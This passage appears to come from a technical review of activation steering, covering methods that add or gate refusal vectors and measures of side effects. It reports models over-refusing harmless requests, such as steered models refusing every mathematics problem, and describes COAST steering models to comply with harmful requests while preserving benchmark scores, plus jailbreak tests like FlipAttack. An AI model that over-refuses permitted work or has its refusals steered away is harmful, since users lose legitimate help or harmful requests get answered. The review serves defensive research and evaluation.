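Suppose a service receives a million requests and one in a thousand is harmful. At the probe's error rates, the system steers 670 of the 1,000 harmful requests and 199,800 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the steered requests are harmless. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 20% to 1% would still leave about 15 false alarms for every harmful request caught.

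A developer can also make each false alarm less harmful, as KL-then-steer does. Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) steer towards a safe answer on the same topic instead of a refusal (*A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering*). Someone whose harmless request triggers the steering would probably still get something useful.

There is little direct evidence on the effect of false alarms, but *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) reports one test. Its method steers a speech model when a user interrupts it, and the researchers triggered the steering at random moments when nobody had interrupted. Answer quality fell gradually as the false triggers became more frequent, broadly as the formula predicts.

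### Comparing requests with a condition vector

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built the test from the same kind of contrast as the steering vector. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect two groups of requests. For a general test of harmfulness, they generated 4,050 harmful requests in 45 categories and paired each with a harmless instruction from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary tasks.
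2. Average the activations over all the tokens of each request, and find the direction along which these averages vary most. This direction is the condition vector.
3. Search for the layer and the similarity threshold that best separate the two groups. The search also decides whether to flag requests above the threshold or below it.
4. When a new request arrives, measure how closely its activations align with the condition vector. If they fall on the harmful side of the threshold, add a refusal vector for the rest of the answer.

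The steering rule gains one factor:

h′ = h + g(h)kv

Here g(h) is 1 for a flagged request and 0 for any other. In Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 8 billion parameters, the search chose layer 7 and a rule that flags requests with a similarity below 0.048. Most of the model has yet to run at layer 7, so testing there avoids the timing problem of the layer-20 probe.

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless requests. In Hermes 2 Pro, refusals of harmful requests rose from 19.3% to 83.3%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. Qwen 1.5 Chat went from 45.8% to 90.7% on harmful requests and from 0% to 2.2% on harmless ones. For comparison, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained heavily for safety, refused 88.4% of harmful requests and 3.0% of harmless ones.

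The method also lets a developer write rules, such as having the model refuse requests that involve either hate speech or legal advice. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything outside one permitted subject, such as health. These restrictions worked best when the permitted subject was very unlike the others. For example, restricting a model to hate speech blocked other subjects more reliably than restricting it to legal opinions did.

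The low rate of false alarms may not hold for other kinds of request, because the harmless requests used to measure it came from Alpaca, as did the harmless examples used to build the test. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to three other models and gave them two sets of mathematics problems. All three models scored 0% on both sets. The researchers traced the failure in Llama 3.1 8B to the condition vector, because most of the problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold and the system therefore steered the model to refuse them.

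XSTest, a common check for over-refusal, barely detected this. It contains 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Llama 3.1 8B answered 92.4% of them without steering and 90.0% with it. Sheng and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and adding mathematics to the harmless examples might well have fixed the problem, but a developer would first have to realise that it was missing.

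### A change that is near zero on harmless requests

Sheng and colleagues' own method, AlphaSteer, has no threshold. It replaces the fixed steering vector with a matrix M, so that the change depends on the activations themselves:

h′ = h + kMh

They choose M so that Mh is close to zero for harmless requests and close to a refusal vector for harmful ones. This takes three steps:

1. Record the activations at the last token of about 14,000 harmless prompts, and find the directions in which these activations are smallest. Directions in which they are exactly zero form the null space.
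2. Build a projection P that keeps only the part of an activation lying in those directions, and require M to have the form WP. Whatever W is, M then ignores everything outside those directions.
3. Choose W by linear regression, so that M turns the activations of 2,000 harmful prompts into approximately the refusal vector.

**Example: a null space with two numbers per activation**

Suppose harmless requests produce activations such as (3,0) and (5,0), and a harmful request produces (3,2). The second coordinate is always zero for harmless requests, so P keeps only that coordinate. If the refusal vector is (1,1), M can add half of the second coordinate to each coordinate. This changes the harmful request's activation by (1,1) and leaves the harmless ones unchanged.

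Suppose an unusual but harmless request produces (4,1). It still gets a change of (0.5,0.5), half the full steering, because the protection covers only requests that resemble the harmless sample.

In practice, the null space is only approximate. Llama 3.1 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, and 14,000 varied prompts will normally produce some activation in every direction. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the weakest directions, typically 60% of the total, as empty, so the change on harmless requests is small but not zero.

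They tested seven kinds of jailbreak, each applied to 100 harmful questions. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. AlpacaEval compares the model's answers with those of the unsteered model, so 50% means equal quality.

| Steering | Jailbreaks refused | XSTest answered | AlpacaEval | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 92.4% | 50.0% | 45% | 81% |
| Refusal vector on every request | 100.0% | 4.0% | 10.4% | 37% | 65% |
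| Condition vector (Lee and colleagues) | 80.6% | 90.0% | 31.1% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 48.1% | 46% | 84% |

AlphaSteer keeps most of the protection that the refusal vector gives when applied to every request, with almost none of the loss in ability. The results were similar for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, which refused 97.3% and 98.2% of jailbreaks and lost less than two points on average across the four ability tests. Sheng and colleagues did not test larger models or reasoning models. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to models that also take images.

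The researchers tested how AlphaSteer handles an unfamiliar subject by removing all the mathematics from the harmless sample and rebuilding the matrix. The largest drop was from 95% to 91% on GSM8K, in Qwen 2.5 7B. That is reassuring, but the test did not make mathematics very unfamiliar. By the researchers' measure, the remaining prompts still covered 92% of the mathematics activations, compared with 97% for the full sample.

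Unfamiliar attacks are a harder test. FlipAttack disguises a request by reversing its characters or words. In one version of the attack, the unsteered model refused none of the requests. With AlphaSteer, it refused none at a strength of 0.4, 18% at 0.45 and 84% at 0.5, the strength used in the main experiment. The matrix probably steers the model less strongly on these requests than on the harmful prompts it was fitted to.

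### Gating tokens and single dimensions

When a yes-or-no test is wrong, it either steers at full strength when it shouldn't or doesn't steer at all when it should. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) varies the strength instead. It trains a small probe at each layer to estimate, between 0 and 1, how strongly the current token resembles the unwanted behaviour, then multiplies the steering strength by that estimate. A doubtful token therefore gets partial steering. Training the probes takes only 32 unwanted examples and 32 neutral ones.

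They compared the methods under the same limits on lost ability. They allowed each method any steering strength that lowered the MMLU score by no more than 3% and raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) by no more than 5%. The table shows how toxic the models' output remained.

| Steering | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
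| Contrastive Activation Addition, always on | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Condition vector (Lee and colleagues) | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| AlphaSteer (Sheng and colleagues) | 11.4% | 6.9% | 16.3% |
| Contrastive Activation Addition with sliding scale | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

If the test for which requests to steer is poor, the results can be worse than steering every request. On Gemma 2 2B, the condition vector left far more toxicity than steering every request did. The model's MMLU score and perplexity with the condition vector were almost identical to those of the unsteered model, which suggests that the test rarely switched the steering on. AlphaSteer also did worse than ungated steering on two of the three models. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues argue that AlphaSteer has too many parameters to fit reliably from little data.

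Even a well-timed intervention usually changes every dimension of the activation. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds two further gates that select which dimensions to change.

The first gate is fixed in advance. It scores each dimension by how often a random example with the unwanted behaviour has a higher value than a random example without it. A dimension that carries no information about the behaviour scores 50%. With 700 examples of each kind, the gate keeps only dimensions that score below about 39% or above about 61%.

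The second gate depends on the current token. It models each dimension's values as two bell curves, one for the unwanted behaviour and one for the wanted behaviour, and steers the dimension only if its current value fits the first curve better. If a dimension averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in other text, with equal spread, the gate steers a value of 1.6 but not one of 0.3.

The full rule is:

h′ = h + k g(h) (a ⊙ b(h)) ⊙ v

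The token-level gate g(h) can be the sliding scale or the condition-vector test. The lists a and b(h) hold a 1 or a 0 for each dimension. The fixed gate sets a and the current-token gate sets b(h). The symbol ⊙ multiplies lists entry by entry.

With the same limits on lost ability, the sliding scale alone reduced toxic continuations in Gemma 3 4B from 6.52% to 3.52%. Adding both gates reduced them to 0.48%. Most of the gain came from the second gate, since adding it without the first reduced them to 1.26%. The improvement was smaller in Qwen 3 1.7B, where toxic continuations fell from 4.06% to 2.32%.

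These gates don't remove side effects. At 0.48% toxicity, Gemma's average probability of a correct MMLU answer had fallen from 0.586 to 0.569, nearly the full 3% drop allowed. The method corrects more for the same amount of damage, but a developer could choose to correct less and do less damage. The second gate also assumes that wanted and unwanted behaviour are equally likely. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest a more cautious setting for services where most requests are harmless, but have not tested one.

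### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

Most of these methods learn from harmful requests and ordinary tasks, which usually differ in subject as well as intent. A test built this way may mainly detect dangerous subjects. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) checked this with probes on five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each probe used the difference in means between harmful requests and Alpaca instructions, with a threshold set to catch about 95% of harmful requests.

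Schwarz then applied the probes to 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic. The probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. Other kinds of probe raised fewer false alarms but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests. False alarms on XSTest stayed low, so relying on that test would again have hidden the problem. Training on matched pairs restored the probes' ability to separate harmful from legitimate requests in the three models where Schwarz tried it, which suggests that much of the problem lies in the choice of training examples.

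Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, found a similar weakness in complete steering systems. The steered models could refuse many harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, while their MMLU scores stayed almost unchanged. The systems tested were a refusal vector applied to every request, the condition-vector method, AlphaSteer, and AdaSteer, which adjusts the strength to the apparent harmfulness of the request. The researchers started with harmful requests that each model had answered, and generated 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless neighbours for each one. Five neighbours kept the structure of the request, and five reused its dangerous words in a harmless context.

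Tests can also fail when requests differ from the training data in other ways. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious requests were more than 98% accurate on familiar data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data. Google had a version of this problem with Gemini. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes are a cheap and useful way to detect misuse, but those trained on short inputs failed on long ones. Training directly on long inputs gave similar results but cost more than ten times as much.

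## Choosing the least disruptive change to the activations

Conditional steering limits which requests receive the steering vector, but the vector still has all its side effects on flagged requests. Other methods try to reduce those side effects by changing what is added to the activations. An activation has thousands of numbers, and requiring a given push towards the target fixes only one combination of them. The developer can choose how the activation changes in other respects, and some choices disturb the model much less than others.

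To compare possible changes, the developer needs a measure of disruption. Some researchers measure how far steering moves the activations along directions the model normally uses, while others measure how much it changes the output probabilities.

### Collateral damage in the activations

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, measure disturbance in the activations. Suppose steering changes an activation from h to x. A feature that the model represents along a direction f then changes by f·(x − h). Squaring this change and averaging over all features gives the collateral damage:

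damage = (x − h)′S(x − h)

The prime turns the change x − h from a column of numbers into a row, so the result is a single number. Nguyen and colleagues use the second-moment matrix of ordinary activations as S, because nobody has a complete list of the model's own features, which would be the ideal source. The matrix's entry in row i and column j is the product of an activation's i-th and j-th numbers, averaged over 100,000 tokens of web text. Damage is high when steering moves an activation along directions in which ordinary activations are large.

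**Example: two shifts with the same push**

This is a simplified illustration, without the length constraint described below. Suppose activations have two numbers that usually rise and fall together, with S = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]. Steering must move the activation by 1 along the target direction, (1,0). Any shift of the form (1,b) does this, and its damage is:

1 + 1.6b + b²

Plain addition uses b = 0 and causes a disruption of 1. Disruption is lowest at b = −0.8, where it is 0.36. The shift (1, −0.8) is 28% longer than (1, 0) but 64% less disruptive, because it hardly moves the activation along the diagonal (1, 1), the direction in which ordinary activations are largest.

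### Steering at a fixed length

The full method, COAST, requires the steered activation to keep its original length and to reach a chosen cosine similarity with the target direction. Keeping the length fixed preserves the scale that later layers were trained on.

Rotating the activation is the simplest way to meet both constraints. Slerp (spherical linear interpolation) turns the activation straight towards the target until it reaches the required alignment. If the target is (1,0), Slerp turns (0.6,0.8) into (0.8,0.6). Plain addition would give (0.8,0.8), which is 13% longer than the original.

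When an activation has more than two numbers, many points satisfy both constraints. If we picture the activations of a given length as a globe with the target at the north pole, these points form one line of latitude. Slerp goes to the nearest point on that line. COAST starts from the same point and moves along the line in the direction that reduces the damage fastest. Nguyen and colleagues proved that following this path to its end gives the lowest possible damage. They took only one step in their experiments, to save time.

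COAST was tested on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It steered them to comply with harmful requests, so a high attack success rate means that the steering worked. Six benchmarks, each cut to 100 questions, measured the models' ability. At the same attack success rate, models steered with COAST were up to 20% more accurate than models steered by plain addition. COAST's attack success rate was up to 30% higher than that of Angular Steering, which rotates activations within one fixed plane.

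Slerp did almost as well as COAST even though it doesn't use S. The table gives averages over the full range of steering strengths.

| Model | Attack success: Slerp | Attack success: COAST | Accuracy: Slerp | Accuracy: COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

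Most of these differences are small enough to be noise. The only consistent gain is on school mathematics (GSM8K), where COAST scored 0.3 to 2.3 points higher in all four models. One step may be too few to show the method's full benefit, since a single step mainly corrects the few directions in which ordinary activations are largest.

Slerp sometimes gives slightly higher accuracy than COAST, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest this is because COAST's step is too large. But they used a step size of 0.3, and they proved that any step size up to 0.5 reduces the damage. COAST's accuracy was lower in those cases even though its step reduced the damage, so either the difference is noise or the damage formula leaves out something that affects accuracy.

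The large advantage over plain addition probably comes instead from how the researchers scaled the changes. For both COAST and Slerp, they multiplied the required alignment by the size of each activation's existing alignment. Tokens unrelated to the target therefore barely changed, and no activation ended up more strongly aligned with the target direction than it began. Plain addition changed every token by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of rotation from the benefit of making smaller changes.

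To check the damage formula, Nguyen and colleagues steered Qwen 2.5 14B at a range of strengths, using plain addition and COAST. Damage and accuracy had a correlation below −0.9 on all six benchmarks. This is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks, because stronger steering both raises the damage and lowers accuracy. Almost any measure of the change's size, including its plain length, would probably correlate strongly with accuracy too. A better test would compare changes of equal length that differ in damage.

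COAST is cheap to run. Generation was 0.9% to 4.0% slower than without steering, and less than 1.5% slower than with Slerp.

Keeping an activation's length fixed does not guarantee effective steering. Xenos and colleagues compared steering methods on three models and four kinds of task, and rotation in a fixed plane scored below plain addition on most of them. In Gemma 2 9B, the score for expressing a requested emotion was 23.2 without steering, 27.2 with rotation and 78.9 with Contrastive Activation Addition. They counted only settings at which the text stayed fluent and relevant to the prompt.

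### Low damage or familiar activations

COAST's formula conflicts with the idea that steering does harm by producing unfamiliar activations. In the example with two numbers, an ordinary activation whose first number is higher by 1 would usually have a second number higher by about 0.8. The formula's least damaging shift raises the first number by 1 but lowers the second by 0.8. By the formula's measure, this does little damage because ordinary activations are small in that direction, but it produces a combination that later layers rarely see. A rule for keeping activations familiar would raise the second number by 0.8, giving the shift (1, 0.8).

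Which rule is better depends on how later layers respond to directions that ordinary text rarely uses. COAST's choice is safe if later layers are mostly unaffected by these directions, but it could be worse than plain addition if they respond unpredictably. The experiment on days of the week supports staying close to familiar activations, because following the curve of real activations worked better than following a straight line. COAST's results are too close to Slerp's to show which rule is better.

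Similar statistics can also clean the steering vector before steering begins. Xenos and colleagues collect activations for several concepts, find the directions in which the target concept's activations are large compared with the others', and keep only the part of the vector that lies in those directions. In their experiment with skewed topics, cleaning raised the steering score from 0.306 to 0.543, nearly as much as removing the known topic direction did. The cleaning needed no topic labels and adds no computation when the model runs, but it needs examples of other concepts for comparison.

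### Disturbance in the output

A change to the activations matters only if it eventually affects what the model writes, so the alternative is to measure the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities. For small changes, this divergence has a simple form.

Let u be the change to the activation. The divergence is zero when u is zero and can never be negative, so it has its minimum there and its slope is zero. The first term that matters is therefore the squared one:

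KL ≈ ½u′Fu

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how steeply the divergence curves upwards in each direction. At the last layer, the model gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If steering there changes each token's score by its own amount δ, u′Fu is the variance of δ across tokens, weighted by their original probabilities. Raising every score equally makes u′Fu zero, because the probabilities stay the same.

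**Example: the approximation with two tokens**

Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, as in the earlier example of KL divergence. Raising the second token's score by 0.847 makes the probabilities equal. The variance of the score change is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.847², or about 0.151, so the formula gives a divergence of 0.075 nats. The exact value is 0.087.

Raising the score by 4 instead gives an estimate of 1.68, but the exact divergence is 1.00. The estimate grows with the square of the change, while the exact divergence here cannot exceed 1.20.

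The formula looks like COAST's, with F in place of S and a factor of one half. F penalises directions along which moving the activations changes the next token, whereas S penalises directions along which ordinary activations are large.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) used this idea at the last layer in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. Their method, dual steering, makes the change that reaches a chosen level of the target with the smallest KL divergence. In one test, they steered Gemma 3 4B from plain verbs towards third-person forms after a phrase ending in "to build and". Dual steering moved probability directly from words like "maintain" to words like "maintains", whereas plain addition moved a good deal of it to the unrelated word "to" along the way.

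Developers usually steer middle layers, where the effect on the output is harder to calculate. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculate how a small change at a middle layer affects the last layer, and use this to carry F back to the middle layer. In two models with 8 billion parameters, nearly all of the effect on the next token came from fewer than ten directions out of 4,096. In principle, a developer therefore has many less disruptive changes to choose from.

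FishBack was tested on three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "running", and compared with other methods at the same change in the target. Adding a difference-in-means vector typically disturbed the probabilities of unrelated tokens 2.2 times as much as FishBack in Llama 3 8B, and 1.8 times as much in Qwen3 8B. FishBack did better in about 70% of cases, so plain addition was still better in many. At the deepest layers tested, FishBack was not significantly better than a version that treated all directions alike.

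Verb forms are easy to target because, unlike flattery or caution, they can be defined by a short list of tokens. The method also needs the equivalent of about 340 partial passes through the model for each context, which is far too slow to repeat for every token in a live service.

### Limiting output changes at run time

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, use ½u′Fu as a penalty while the model is running. Their method, MISVO, generates a batch of responses to a prompt, scores them with a separate reward model, and adjusts the steering vectors to raise the score while keeping the penalty low. It repeats this process for 16 or 32 rounds. It uses a separate vector for each token position and does not use contrast pairs. It computes F from the first batch, before any steering.

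MISVO had the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task, though in one of those six it tied with picking the best of the same number of unsteered responses. Entesari and colleagues also compared penalties on 100 prompts, using a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The KL divergence in the table is the total over a response.

| Method | Reward | Length of steering vectors | KL divergence |
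|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 256 unsteered responses | 8.89 | – | – |
| Steering, no penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162 |
| Penalty on plain length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |
| Penalty on KL divergence itself | 8.49 | 459 | 120 |
| Penalty on ½u′Fu (MISVO) | 9.60 | 340 | 48 |

MISVO's vectors were 28% shorter than those without a penalty, and the divergence was 71% lower. If divergence grew with the square of the length, shortening the vectors would have cut it by only about half. The rest of the reduction probably comes from choosing better directions. Penalising plain length almost eliminated the divergence, but it left the reward below that of choosing the best unsteered response. A weaker length penalty might have done better.

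Even MISVO's changes were not tiny. They totalled 48 nats over responses of at most 512 tokens, which is at least 0.09 nats per token. The same reward model guided the steering and graded the results, so some of the gain may come from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. MISVO also generates 256 to 1,024 responses for each prompt, which is too much computation for most live services.

A developer can instead keep an ordinary steering vector and use the KL divergence to choose its strength. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, did this to shorten the step-by-step reasoning that models write before answering. They computed the vector from 50 pairs of long and short solutions. Apart from a correction for curvature, their limit on the steering strength is:

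k = 2√ε / a

Here ε is the largest divergence allowed per token, which they set at 0.001 nats, and a is the size of the change in token scores when k = 1. They estimated a as the median over 50 activations, so about half of those activations were more sensitive than the formula assumes. Keeping the divergence within ε is therefore a sensible target, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

The method cut the length of reasoning on competition mathematics by 50.7% in QwQ-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, and accuracy rose slightly. This shows that a very small divergence per token can accompany a large change in the whole answer. Small shifts in probability add up over thousands of tokens, and an early change can alter the rest of the response.

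### Scaling neurons within a KL budget

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, apply the penalty to individual neurons, the units inside each layer whose outputs the layer combines and adds to the running total. They do not add a vector. Their method multiplies each neuron's output by its own fixed factor, which they find as follows:

1. Collect the model's own responses that show a wanted or unwanted behaviour, and mark the key words, such as "not ethical" in a refusal.
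2. For each neuron, calculate g, the effect of a small increase in its output on the probability of the marked words. The sign depends on whether the developer wants more or fewer of those words.
3. Calculate F, the neuron's effect on the model's predictions when it continues passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.
4. Multiply the neuron's output by 1 + cg/(F + λ). The constant c comes from the total KL budget, and λ prevents extreme values when F is close to zero.

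A neuron therefore changes most if it strongly affects the target behaviour and hardly affects ordinary text. A developer can build the factors into the weights so that steering adds no computation at run time, but the change applies to every request, as with fine-tuning. To steer only flagged requests, the developer would have to apply the factors while the model runs.

Each cell in the table gives the rate of unwanted behaviour, then ability, both in percent. Ability is the average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. "No KL penalty" is a simpler version that selects neurons by g alone and scales them all equally.

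| Behaviour and model | Unmodified | Contrastive Activation Addition | Fine-tuning | No KL penalty | CANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, Llama 3 8B | 14.0 / 68.9 | 14.8 / 60.2 | 2.8 / 65.1 | 1.3 / 60.3 | 1.0 / 65.3 |
| Harmful answers, Qwen3 4B | 15.5 / 74.5 | 14.0 / 65.1 | 8.0 / 74.1 | 1.5 / 71.6 | 1.8 / 73.4 |
| Toxic text, Llama 2 7B | 37.3 / 36.5 | 34.5 / 35.4 | 17.8 / 34.6 | 17.0 / 36.2 | 16.5 / 37.9 |
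| Toxic text, Qwen3 4B | 19.2 / 74.5 | 19.5 / 75.0 | 4.5 / 73.9 | 4.3 / 72.8 | 1.0 / 75.0 |
| False answers, Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8 / 73.1 | 14.8 / 70.6 | 12.0 / 71.5 | 3.3 / 68.8 | 0.8 / 73.0 |
| False answers, Qwen3 4B | 32.5 / 74.8 | 31.0 / 75.0 | 28.8 / 73.5 | 30.0 / 74.4 | 29.8 / 74.9 |

CANS has the best overall balance in most rows. In Llama 3 8B, it reduces harmful answers about as much as the simpler version but keeps five more points of ability. Some of that gain may come from giving each neuron its own factor, since the simpler version lacks both this and the penalty. Contrastive Activation Addition is a weak comparison because it barely changed the target behaviours. The fine-tuning results also depend on CANS, because Wu and colleagues stopped training early if the fine-tuned model either lost more ability than CANS or controlled the behaviour better.

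The fall in false answers from 17.8% to 0.8% may overstate the benefit, because a model can give fewer false answers by declining more questions. Wu and colleagues trained CANS to encourage phrases such as "I don't know", and they scored only whether answers were truthful, not whether they were informative. None of the ability tests checks for over-refusal either, and in PatchBench, over-refusal did not show up in MMLU scores.

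### What the measures miss

#### Behaviours that are rare in the reference text

COAST and CANS both measure disturbance on a sample of ordinary text, so they give little or no protection to features that are rare or absent in that sample. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 but is active in only one token in 10,000. It adds about 0.0001 to S, so cancelling it completely adds almost nothing to the measured disturbance. Cancelling a feature of the same strength that is always active would add 10,000 times as much.

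Refusal is a behaviour of this kind, because web pages and Wikipedia articles rarely contain harmful requests. A change could therefore weaken refusal while the measured disruption stays low. COAST's experiments come close to showing this, since they deliberately made models comply with harmful requests while largely preserving their benchmark scores.

Wu and colleagues also tried a set of instructions and responses as the reference text, and got results similar to those with Wikipedia. This suggests that the choice between two general collections matters little. It is weaker evidence about languages, professional subjects or safety behaviours that are scarce in both.

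Developers can add examples of a rare behaviour to the reference text or give it more weight, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest. They can also remove the part of the vector that weakens safety. Either way, they have to know in advance which behaviours need protection.

#### Large changes and later tokens

The Fisher formula is accurate only for small changes, but useful steering often requires large ones. The direction it chooses seems to be more reliable than its estimate of the disruption. Wang and colleagues tested this on small artificial models where they could calculate the best direction exactly. They used changes typically 82 to 1,183 times larger than the size at which they could prove the estimate accurate, yet the formula's direction was almost identical to the best one.

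Wu and colleagues halved the output of 8,000 neurons at a time in real models, and nearly all their estimates of the divergence were within 20% of the measured value. A developer can reasonably use the formula to choose a change, but should then measure the divergence with steering switched on.

FishBack measures only the effect on the next token. A change at a middle layer also affects later tokens, because the model uses earlier activations to generate them. A direction that appears to have no side effects on the next token could therefore alter the answer several sentences later. MISVO avoids part of this problem by steering after the last layer, where a change can affect later text only by changing which tokens the model chooses.

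## How far a model can be steered before its abilities fall

A developer with an ordinary steering vector has to decide how large k can safely be. Panickssery and colleagues stopped increasing k when the text began to degrade, which someone has to judge by reading it. Raj instead set a fixed limit on how much ability the model could lose, chose the strongest steering within that limit, and checked whether the steered model still met it on new questions.

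The experiment applied Contrastive Activation Addition to four models: Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. It covered seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct (favouring the model's continued operation), myopic reward (favouring immediate rewards) and coordination with other AI systems.

### Choosing a strength under a fixed limit

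The protocol keeps the questions used to choose a setting separate from those used to test it:

1. Build a vector at every layer from one part of the contrast pairs, and rescale the vectors so that all seven behaviours have the same length at a given layer.
2. On a second part, find the layer where steering up and down moves the behaviour most. Abilities play no role in this choice.
3. At that layer, try strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, and measure accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag.
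4. Rule out any strength that may have lowered one of the three scores by more than the limit. Of the rest, keep the one that changes the behaviour most. If no strength qualifies, leave the model unsteered.
5. Freeze the setting and test it on unseen behaviour questions and unseen ability questions. A failure does not lead to a new choice.

Raj used limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions give 56 settings at each limit.

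The best layers were 11 to 16 in the three models with 32 layers, and 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5. The protocol selects the layer before the strength, so it excludes layers with a slightly weaker effect but much less damage. Searching over layers and strengths together might give better results.

### Results on unseen questions

The changes in behaviour carried over almost completely to unseen questions. Across the 109 distinct settings with steering switched on, the probability of the wanted answer rose by an average of 12.5 points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 on the unseen ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of gains was 0.945, where 1 would mean that the settings were in exactly the same order on both.

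Abilities held up less well than effects on behaviour. In the table, an effect on behaviour "held" if it was clearly above zero on the unseen questions, and abilities "held" if the results of all three tests stayed within the limit.

| Limit | Settings with steering on | Behaviour held | Abilities held | Both held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 |
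| 5 points | 56 | – | – | 43 |

At the 1-point limit, the protocol left the model unsteered in 32 of the 56 cases, so only 16% of all cases ended with a setting that passed. This rose to 71% at 3 points and 77% at 5 points. At 1 point, four of Mistral's five settings passed, but none of Llama 2's three did. At 3 points, Mistral had the lowest pass rate, with 8 of 14, and Qwen2.5 had the highest, with 12 of 14.

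The 1-point results look worse than they are because Raj compared the limit with the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, not with the measured loss. The lower end is roughly the largest loss still compatible with the data. With about 1,500 questions, that loss can exceed one point even when nothing has changed.

**Example: a harmless setting that fails**

Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, with as many gains as losses, so accuracy stays the same. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(0.05/1,500), or about 0.58 percentage points. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors below zero, at −1.1 points, so the setting fails the 1-point limit but easily passes the 3-point limit.

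A setting has to pass all three tests, which makes failure even more likely. Some settings near the limit also pass the first set of questions by luck, and these tend to score lower on new questions. Failing a 1-point limit is therefore weak evidence of real damage. To enforce such a tight limit, a developer would need several times as many test questions.

### Losses outside the protected tests

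Raj then evaluated the settings chosen at the 3-point limit on two tests that had not been used to select them. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell by an average of 10.24 percentage points. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, rose by an average of 6.63%.

The mathematics test had only 64 questions, and the fall in score was clearly above zero in only 14 of the 56 cases. If a quarter of the answers change between right and wrong, the standard error is about 6 points, so a real loss of 10 points would often go undetected in a single case. The other 42 cases are therefore not evidence that mathematical ability was unaffected. The average across cases is more reliable, but every case used the same 64 questions, so an unrepresentative set would affect them all.

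The perplexity result uses 32,768 tokens per model and is much more reliable. Perplexity also rose steadily with steering strength, with a rank correlation of 0.819 between the length of the added vector, relative to a typical activation, and the loss in predicting text.

Mathematics scores probably fall further partly because a GSM8K answer takes many steps, with the vector active at each one, whereas MMLU and ARC-Challenge need only one choice. A small disturbance can cause an early mistake that spoils the rest of the answer. A developer whose product writes long answers should therefore include at least one long-answer test among the protected ones.

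### Whether the vector itself causes the effect

Any push to the activations may change some answers. To test whether the direction matters, Raj compared the real vector in each of the 109 settings with 20 control vectors of each of three kinds. The last column counts the settings where the real vector had a larger effect than the 97.5th percentile of its controls, which with only 20 controls means a larger effect than nearly all of them.

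| Control | What it shares with the real vector | Real vector clearly stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Length | 105 of 109 |
| Shuffled labels | Length, examples and method of calculation | 79 of 109 |
| Random direction, matched KL | Disturbance to answers about other behaviours | 92 of 109 |

The first control rules out the size of the added vector as the explanation. For the second, Raj swapped the two examples in each contrast pair with a probability of one half before averaging, to test whether the examples produce the effect regardless of their order. For the third, which rules out general disruption of the output, Raj adjusted the strength of random vectors until their KL divergence on 48 unrelated prompts was within 10% of the real vector's. On average, all three kinds of control had almost no effect on the target behaviour.

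None of the three controls shows that the vector carries only the intended behaviour. They remove any accidental difference between the two groups of examples, such as length, along with the behaviour, so they can't separate the effects of the two. The vector that made Yuan and Vlachos's small model prefer the label "contradiction" could have passed all three.

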